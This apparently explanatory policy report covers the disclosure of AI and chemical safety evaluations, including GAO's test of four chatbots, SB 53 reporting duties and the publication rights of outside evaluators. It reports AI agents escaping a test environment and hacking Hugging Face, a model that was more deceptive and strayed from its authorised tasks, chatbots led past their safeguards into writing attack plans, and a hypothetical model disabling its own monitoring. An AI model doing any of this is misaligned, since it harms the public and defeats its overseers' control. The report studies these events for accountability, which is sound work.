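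Federal officials have also restricted access to information that the 1999 law left public. In 2024, EPA put other parts of the plans, such as plants' accident histories, in an online tool, which it took down in April 2025.

### The test of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) secretly tested whether popular AI chatbots would help someone plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, names the products (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and concludes that all four produced information that could help an attacker. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire requested the work.

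Investigators randomly assigned two products to a scenario involving a bomb and two to an attack on the electricity grid, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. At some point, each product refused a request, deleted information or suspended an account. The investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques and obtained a plan from each product in under 12 hours. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable.

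IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one of the chatbots' plans proposed a date when the targeted event was not taking place, and that others included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. The investigators left some instructions untested for safety reasons.

GAO published the conclusion, the general type of each attack and the companies' replies. It withheld the prompts, the methods for getting past the safeguards and the details of the plans. It also labelled the products A to D in the results, so readers cannot tell which one produced which plan. According to IBTimes UK, the reason was concern that others could reproduce the experiments.

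The terrorism concern is a strong reason to withhold the details of the plans, and the prompts and methods, which might still work on some products. It is a weaker reason to withhold the product names, because GAO had already said that all four failed. A better reason to withhold the names is that the comparison would mislead. The products faced different scenarios, and MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic, which makes Claude, that there were too few trials to compare them. A similar concern about accuracy underlies section 6(b). A school choosing a chatbot would learn from the report that none of the four was safe against a determined user, but not which was safest, which GAO did not know either.

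Withholding the method also makes the conclusion harder to check. Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured how much the chatbots added to what a person could find without them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the work. OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate the chatbot's contribution from the investigators' own knowledge and research. An outsider cannot settle that dispute without seeing the conversations.

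The companies also need the details to repair their products. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked GAO for anything more it could share "so that we can reproduce the results". OpenAI evidently had enough detail to replay the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. GAO could reasonably give each company the full record of its own product's test and keep it from everyone else. Senators and independent experts could read the full version under similar conditions and judge how much of each plan came from the chatbot.

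In an earlier government test in October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and found 139 ways around the safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, NIST never published the finished report. People familiar with the report told *WIRED* magazine that officials wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment. Some of the 139 methods may have been too dangerous to publish, but that may not have required withholding the whole report, since GAO has since published a more alarming conclusion without describing any methods.

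### One invented page, line by line

Suppose a firm tests a chemical it calls K-17 on rats and writes a one-page report. The table shows which lines it could keep from the public under four sets of rules. The TSCA column assumes the firm sells K-17 as an industrial chemical, and the pesticide columns assume the firm sells it as a mould-killer. The public-records column assumes a federal agency holds the report and no special statute applies. "Private" means the firm can probably keep the line secret if it has always done so and disclosure would foreseeably harm its business.

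| Line in the report | TSCA | US pesticide law | US public-records law alone | EU pesticide rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's name | Yes | No, the label shows it | Private | No |
| The technician's name | Yes | Yes | Yes, for privacy | Yes |
| K-17's chemical name | Only if it reveals the process | No, the label shows it | Private | No |
| "K-17 is 12 per cent of the product; the rest is two solvents" | Yes | The solvents only | Private | Yes, unless needed to judge safety |
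| "We make it at 140°C with a nickel catalyst" | Yes | Yes | Private | Yes, unless needed to judge safety |
| "80 rats, in four groups, breathed 0, 10, 50 or 250 parts per million for 90 days" | No | No | Private | No |
| "Lung scarring in 5 of 20 rats at 50 parts per million and 14 of 20 at 250" | No | No | Private | No |
| "Conclusion: long exposure at 50 parts per million damages the lungs" | No | No | Private | No |
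| "Launch in spring; forecast sales of $4 million" | Yes | Yes | Private | Yes |

Under TSCA, a reader would learn that K-17 scarred rats' lungs, at what dose, and how the laboratory found out. But if EPA accepted all the firm's confidentiality claims, the reader would not learn who sells K-17 or how much of it is in the product, so a painter could read the study and still not know whether K-17 was in the tin. The safety data sheet gives some of the missing information to people who use the product at work, but a shopper has no right to one.

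Section 6(b) would not remove any of these lines. If K-17 were in a consumer product and the Consumer Product Safety Commission held the report, the commission would normally have to give the manufacturer 15 days to comment before releasing anything that identified the firm.

Suppose a firm's safety evaluation estimated that a ruptured tank could endanger 6,200 people within 1.8 miles, and the firm included this estimate in its risk management plan. Under a 1999 law, federal officials could show the figure to a visitor in a reading room but could not put the scenario online. The firm could still publish it, because the law restricts only officials. If the evaluation also explained how to disable the tank's pressure alarm, the firm should remove that explanation from every public copy and send it to whoever maintains the alarm.

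### Signs of over-redaction

The first thing to check is whether each gap has a stated reason. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency must normally mark how much it has removed and which exemption it relied on, and it must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the secret parts. Without a label, readers can't tell whether a redaction hides the name of a catalyst or a report of a death. A short label such as "manufacturing temperature" lets them see that the gap does not affect the finding, without giving competitors anything useful.

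Withholding an evaluation's conclusion is more suspicious than withholding its methods. The sentence about lung damage at 50 parts per million would not help anyone make K-17, and GAO published its conclusion without including a single prompt. A holder that removes the conclusion along with the methods is probably protecting its reputation. One exception is a ranking of plants by potential casualties, which is also a list of targets. Publishing conclusions without methods causes trouble too. When EFSA did this, readers could not check its findings.

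The length of the public version can also suggest that too much was removed. EPA requires companies that claim confidentiality to supply a public copy with only the claimed information removed, and it may treat a blank or much-shortened copy as deficient. The company then has ten working days to correct it, after which EPA may deny the claim. Readers can make a similar check by comparing the public version with its table of contents, or with the firm's patents and data sheets. Redacting a chemical's name does not keep it secret if a data sheet already gives it.

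The holder should also keep a complete copy. NASA told its contractor to delete the pilot survey data, and if the contractor had obeyed and NASA had lost its own copy, no court or auditor could have checked the agency's reasons for secrecy. With a complete copy, the holder can also restore a passage when the reason for removing it expires, for example when a patent reveals the process or a company fixes the flaw that a prompt exploited. California's law on frontier models requires developers to justify their redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

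Readers of the public copy can only look for these signs. To know whether a redaction was justified, someone independent has to compare the redacted copy with the original. A judge can do this in a freedom of information case, and METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, has done it in its disputes with developers.

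## Publishing and filing AI evaluation results

AI developers were publishing safety test results before any law required them to. Companies usually released a system card with each new model and decided for themselves which tests to describe and in how much detail. That changed for the largest developers on 1 January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. The European Union has imposed duties on developers of the most capable models since August 2025 and has been able to fine them since August 2026.

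The United States has no federal equivalent. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public. Existing federal rules mostly do not apply unless the behaviour leads to something like a data breach, harm to consumers or a loss that matters to investors.

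### Late and missing system cards

In February 2025 OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that carries out long research tasks online, and published its system card about three weeks later. In March Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published a card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later.

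All three companies had signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that included being open about how they managed severe risks. The commitments were unenforceable and set no deadline for publishing a system card. By the time a late card appeared, customers had been using the model for weeks.

California's SB 53 opens with legislative findings that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public. The committee analysis *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), written for legislators just before the final vote, adds that cards vary so much in detail that readers may wrongly think one model is safer than another. It also quotes a comparison with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

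### Who must report in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. The threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

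Only large developers have to disclose test results. When a smaller frontier developer releases a model, it must publish its website address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train one of the world's most capable models and publish no evaluation of it. Shortly before the bill passed, lawmakers responded to opponents by raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million.

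Even large developers have to report only on catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
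- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, as well as most of the harms that ordinary users face. The law does not require a developer to tell anyone about a completed study showing that its chatbot gives dangerous advice to people with diabetes.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions that set these thresholds. Training methods are becoming more efficient, so a fixed computing threshold could eventually miss dangerous models.

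### What large developers publish at release

A large developer must first publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The developer writes the framework itself but must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models internally. It must review the framework at least once a year. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new version and explain why it made the change.

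The company must also comply with the framework it wrote. This makes its voluntary promises legally binding, because the state can fine it for breaking them.

Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, the company must publish a transparency report summarizing the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow the framework. A system card that contains all this is enough. Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro results three weeks after release, which this rule would not have allowed if the model was large enough to be covered.

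"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, so a preview for a few chosen customers requires a report. Giving a model to an outside company mainly to test or develop it does not require one. A "substantially modified" version of a model needs a new report, but each developer explains in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

The act doesn't specify how long or detailed a summary must be. According to the committee's analysis, the act sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A company could comply with a few paragraphs, although the largest developers' system cards are usually much longer.

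### Confidential summaries of internal use

Developers use their most capable models themselves, often for months before release, to write code and do research. A model that can get around its monitoring could cause harm during this period. SB 53 therefore requires a large developer to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing.

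An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Lawmakers removed that requirement in September 2025, and the summaries are now exempt from the state's public records law. OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to see them.

The internal-use summaries are subject to stricter confidentiality than other reports under the act. OES and the attorney general may pass on reports of serious incidents, and reports from employees protected by the act, to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027, OES must also produce an annual account of incidents that does not name companies. Neither provision mentions the internal-use summaries. OES must review the incident reports that developers send, but the act does not specify what it should do with the summaries.

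There is a good argument for keeping some of this confidential, because an assessment might describe how a model evaded its monitoring, which could help someone who had stolen the model. But telling the public that a company had filed a summary, and which risks it covered, would not help a thief. The EPA publishes most of a substantial-risk notice and lets companies claim confidentiality for the rest, while California keeps the whole summary secret.

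### Misleading statements, redactions and penalties

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Both rules exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban matters because an accurate summary can still mislead, as Arconic's passing fire test did.

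Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the removed text for five years.

The act's redaction clause applies when a developer removes something from a document, but the act requires only summaries. A developer that leaves an unfavorable result out of its summary from the start has redacted nothing, so it does not have to mark or justify the omission, or keep the underlying evaluation. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to retain their results. The state could still use the ban on misleading statements if the omission made the summary materially misleading, but it would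 first have to learn of the missing result.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes nothing violates the act but cannot be fined under it.

### Reports of incidents

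Separately, SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Lawmakers narrowed the definition of an incident late in the bill's progress, mostly to events that cause actual harm. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe on the scale described above. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

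In July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The incident alarmed Congress but may not have met California's definition of a critical safety incident. No report suggests that anyone was hurt or that the damage approached $1 billion, so its classification would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much the episode increased catastrophic risk.

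### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Lawmakers then amended it to follow SB 53 closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

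The EU relies more on the regulator. Its AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

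Under the code, a company sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. The report must describe the company's evaluations, explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, and normally be unredacted. If the company has acted in good faith, it may send an interim report and finish the full one within 15 working days. It has to publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

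In California, the public receives a summary, but the state does not automatically receive the full evaluation of a released model. In the EU, the regulator receives a detailed report and the public may receive nothing. A company that operates in both places must meet both requirements, so in practice Europeans can read the Californian summary.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
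| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, with some discretion |
| Report at release | Public summary | Public summary | Model report to the AI Office |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
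| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum European fine is far larger for a big company, and could reach €300 million for one with a turnover of €10 billion. The Commission can also demand documents and carry out its own evaluations, while SB 53 gives OES no power to ask for more than a developer has sent. But companies that placed models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

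### One model's calendar

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue trains a model in California and plans to sell it in the United States and the EU. The developer has signed the EU code and told OES it will report on internal use at the end of each quarter.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | What the firm owes, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The firm settles on a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations | Notice to the European Commission by 16 March |
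| 8 June | Its safety team finishes assessing catastrophic risk | Nothing yet |
| 15 June | Engineers start using the model to write code | Nothing yet |
| 30 June | The quarter ends | A confidential summary to OES of its assessment of internal use |
| 20 July | An outside evaluator receives access to test the model | Nothing, because this is not deployment |
| 30 September | The quarter ends | Another confidential summary to OES of any new assessment |
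| 12 October | The firm releases the model | A public transparency report under SB 53, and a model report to the AI Office |
| 16 November | The firm releases a retrained version | A new public report, if the firm considers the change substantial |

The public learns the results 18 weeks after the safety team finished its assessment. During that time the firm was using the model to write its code, and only OES had any account of the risk. The European notice in March reports that a large model is coming, but it contains no test results because the tests had not yet taken place.

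When OES receives a summary also depends on the schedule the firm chooses. If the firm had told OES that it would report every six months, at the end of May and November, OES would have received its first summary seven weeks after the model's release. The act doesn't define what makes a schedule reasonable.

### Models that a company never releases

If the firm had cancelled the model on 1 October, it would not have had to publish anything about the model, including the fact that it existed. The transparency report is due on deployment, and the European model report is due when the model goes on the market. OES would have held at most two confidential summaries.

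In a similar case, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said it fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. The newspaper reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

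OpenAI deserves some credit for finding a problem and holding back a product, which is what safety testing is for. But the public learned of the tests through a newspaper. The reports gave a general description, without the number of tests, the rate of deception or a comparison with models already on sale. Other developers could have used that information, because their next models might show the same behaviour.

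American pesticide law has the same gap for products that a company abandons before registration. The gap is more serious for AI because an abandoned pesticide usually stays in a laboratory, while an unreleased model may be in use on its developer's own computers and could reach the internet if the safeguards fail. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on experimental models.

### The missing risk tiers

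OpenAI publishes a Preparedness Framework, which describes its own approach to severe risks. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy SB 53 and the EU code. The second document covers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It sets out three tiers for each except manipulation, for which OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory.

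In September the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave no tiers for any category. The cards did rate the models under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said companies choose their own rules and the law only requires them to follow them.

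OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted with regulatory requirements.

The framework gives OpenAI some discretion, since it says the company estimates risks using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. OpenAI could also argue that a summary under SB 53 does not have to use the same labels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three versions of the model as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. It says none reached that level for AI self-improvement, which the newer framework lists as a source of loss of control.

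The Midas Project has a stronger case on loss of control as a whole. In its framework, OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and reviews the tiers in each category before it accepts the remaining risk. If it did this for GPT-6 Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the result. If it did not, it seems to have departed from its own framework. A good-faith disagreement about wording might lower the penalty, but the act's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements, not missing documents.

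Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, less than a third of what DuPont paid over PFOA in 2005.

By early December California had not announced any action over the missing tiers, but it had acted against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, asking for more information about cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

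The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, did not follow its internal policies, and admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports and will keep working with the attorney general's office, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

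The state may have preferred the older laws because they allow broader remedies. SB 53 provides for a fine, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. More than eight months after SB 53 took effect, the state still needed subpoenas to ask about losses of control during testing. If OpenAI had sent OES any summaries of internal-use risk, they evidently did not contain the answers to the attorney general's questions.

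### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further than California by requiring audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) introduced it on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that an independent organisation would have to determine that a developer's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Developers would also have to publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents.

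California's SB 53 would also have required audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement in the same round of amendments that cut the penalties. OpenAI now supports the audit requirement in the federal bill but has not endorsed the whole bill.

The main dispute is about state laws. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could have prevented California from closing the gaps in SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would make the federal rules a minimum, leaving more protective state laws in force. The full text had not appeared by the end of November.

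Technology companies want a single national standard because complying with different state laws is expensive. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers all state AI laws, of which frontier model laws are a small part. A company that already writes one document for California and the EU would probably spend little more to comply with New York's law.

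The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. By mid-September House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills not enacted before this Congress ends in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, while President Trump favours self-policing by the industry and in September signed a voluntary accord with its leaders. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

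### Whether developers should write their own rules

SB 53 lets each developer decide how to test its models and which results count as dangerous. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach, which they call "trust but verify", because the companies have most of the technical expertise and AI changes so quickly that a test written into a statute could soon be useless. They also argue that if companies have to disclose their methods and results, the government can gather evidence before it decides on stricter rules.

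Rules that a company writes can also be more specific than those a legislature would write, which makes them easier to check. The Midas Project made its allegation by comparing OpenAI's framework with its system cards. Before 2026, a similar comparison could have embarrassed a company but not led to a fine.

However, a company that risks a fine for breaking its promises has a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI because OpenAI had described four categories and set out tiers for them. A competitor that promised only to "evaluate risks as appropriate" would have been much harder to accuse.

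The company also gets to interpret its own words. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but called the framework's wording "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had clarified that extra safeguards were necessary only if a high cyber risk came with the ability to work independently for long periods, an ability it believed the model lacked. This may be what OpenAI always meant, but it published the clarification with the model that the rule would have affected.

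Companies are also hard to compare when each writes its own rules. One developer's "High" and another's "tier 2" may describe the same ability or very different ones, so a hospital choosing between two models has no common scale.

California's "trust but verify" approach is weak on verification. SB 53 does not require an audit, and nobody has to compare a summary with the evaluation behind it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 should not be the final word and that the state needs to strengthen its capacity to assess models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI itself thought California's rules should go beyond reporting. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026) that models become harder to oversee as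 they become more powerful.

A drug company chooses which outcomes its clinical trials measure, but has to register them and report on every one. A similar rule for AI would let developers keep choosing their tests, but require them to register the planned tests with a regulator before training ends and report on every one. OpenAI would then have had to give a result for loss of control or explain why there was none. GPT-6.1 Astra would have had an entry in the register even though nobody outside the company could buy it. Competitors could learn a lot from a public register of unreleased models, so the regulator might keep each entry confidential until the developer released or abandoned the model. Developers already notify the European Commission about large models before release, so the extra work would mainly be listing the tests.

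## Who decides what outside evaluators of AI may publish

SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it does not give those evaluators a right to publish. Its redaction clause covers only documents the developer itself publishes. An evaluator's freedom to publish therefore depends on its contract with the developer, which can refuse access to anyone who will not sign.

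Much of the public evidence about these contracts comes from METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI models could cause catastrophes by acting on their own. METR usually opens a report by stating what the company could change in it.

### What the contract settles

An evaluator can report only on what the company shows it, so access is the first limit on what it can publish. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). In other cases, METR has had only a document to review.

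The scope of an evaluation determines which questions the evaluator answers, and for which models and dates. A company that cannot edit the report can still keep a subject out of it by excluding that subject from the scope.

The contract also sets what the company can do with a draft. A right to comment lets it point out errors, while a right of approval lets it block the whole report. The June test was done under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Lawyers can reasonably check a draft for secrets, but a communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation, which is a poor reason to change a safety finding.

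A company's power to redact a report can be narrower than a power to block its publication, depending on the contract's wording. Some contracts list what the company may remove, such as customers' data. Others let it remove anything that is not already public, which covers most of what an evaluator learns inside a company. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

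Delaying publication gives the company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software commonly give the developer 90 days to fix them before publishing. A delay with no time limit lets the company block publication indefinitely.

Notice is the evaluator's right to tell readers that the company removed something and, ideally, whether it mattered. METR calls its version a redaction summary statement. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR used the statement to assure readers that the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

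The last term is protection against retaliation. After an unwelcome report, a company could end the evaluator's access or exclude the evaluator from the next round of testing. Companies may never need to make such a threat. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model switched off its own monitoring in 14 of 200 trials by exploiting a flaw in the company's logging software, and the company would prefer to keep the finding secret.

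| The company's rights | What the public could read |
|---|---|
| Veto | Nothing, or whatever version the company accepts |
| Redaction of any non-public information, without notice | "We tested the monitoring", with no sign that a result is missing |
| The same redaction right, with notice | "The company removed a result that was important to our conclusion about monitoring" |
| Redaction of customer data, legally privileged material and details of the model's design only | "The model switched off its monitoring in 14 of 200 trials" |
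| The same narrow right, with a delay of up to 60 days | The same sentence two months later, when the company may have fixed the flaw |

Under the last two contracts, a responsible evaluator would still leave out how the model exploited the flaw.

### What the companies promised and what they sought

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He wanted the evaluators to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

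The evaluators replied with their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, published an open letter on 18 September. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), it asked for:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as the company's own risk assessors have;
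- direct access to the board and other governing bodies;
- freedom to publish results;
- protection from retaliation;
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialities and points of view.

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed the letter, and by mid-October more than 200 researchers had done so. The organisations behind it would benefit from generous terms, since some of them expected to do the evaluations. But readers of their reports would want most of the conditions too.

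Reuters reported on 13 October that the companies' position was less generous in private than in public. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One of the sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

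Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account misdescribed some of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

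These replies leave much of the story unrefuted. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval over some reports. OpenAI's denial concerned approval of the whole text, which a company may not need if it can redact any confidential information. Still, in June OpenAI had required METR to get such approval, so its October position was an improvement.

On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms for METR. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that this access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of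 information Anthropic removed and whether it considers the removal justified.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a system with three levels of outside evaluators. Those at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, and only METR is at the highest level. SecureBio's subject may justify some caution, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen is dangerous. But that is a reason to remove the details, and the permission rule also lets Anthropic block publication of SecureBio's conclusions.

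OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. "Confidential information" is a wider category than Anthropic's list, so what the assessors can publish will depend largely on how OpenAI applies it.

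### A harsh review that lost nothing

Five days after Anthropic announced the new access, METR published a review it had written under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims Anthropic did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it.

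Anthropic did neither. METR adjusted some wording and methodology after hearing the company's comments, but changed none of its conclusions. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but it attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR had read some examples that Anthropic removed from the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026). METR could not describe them, but it told readers that they had led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

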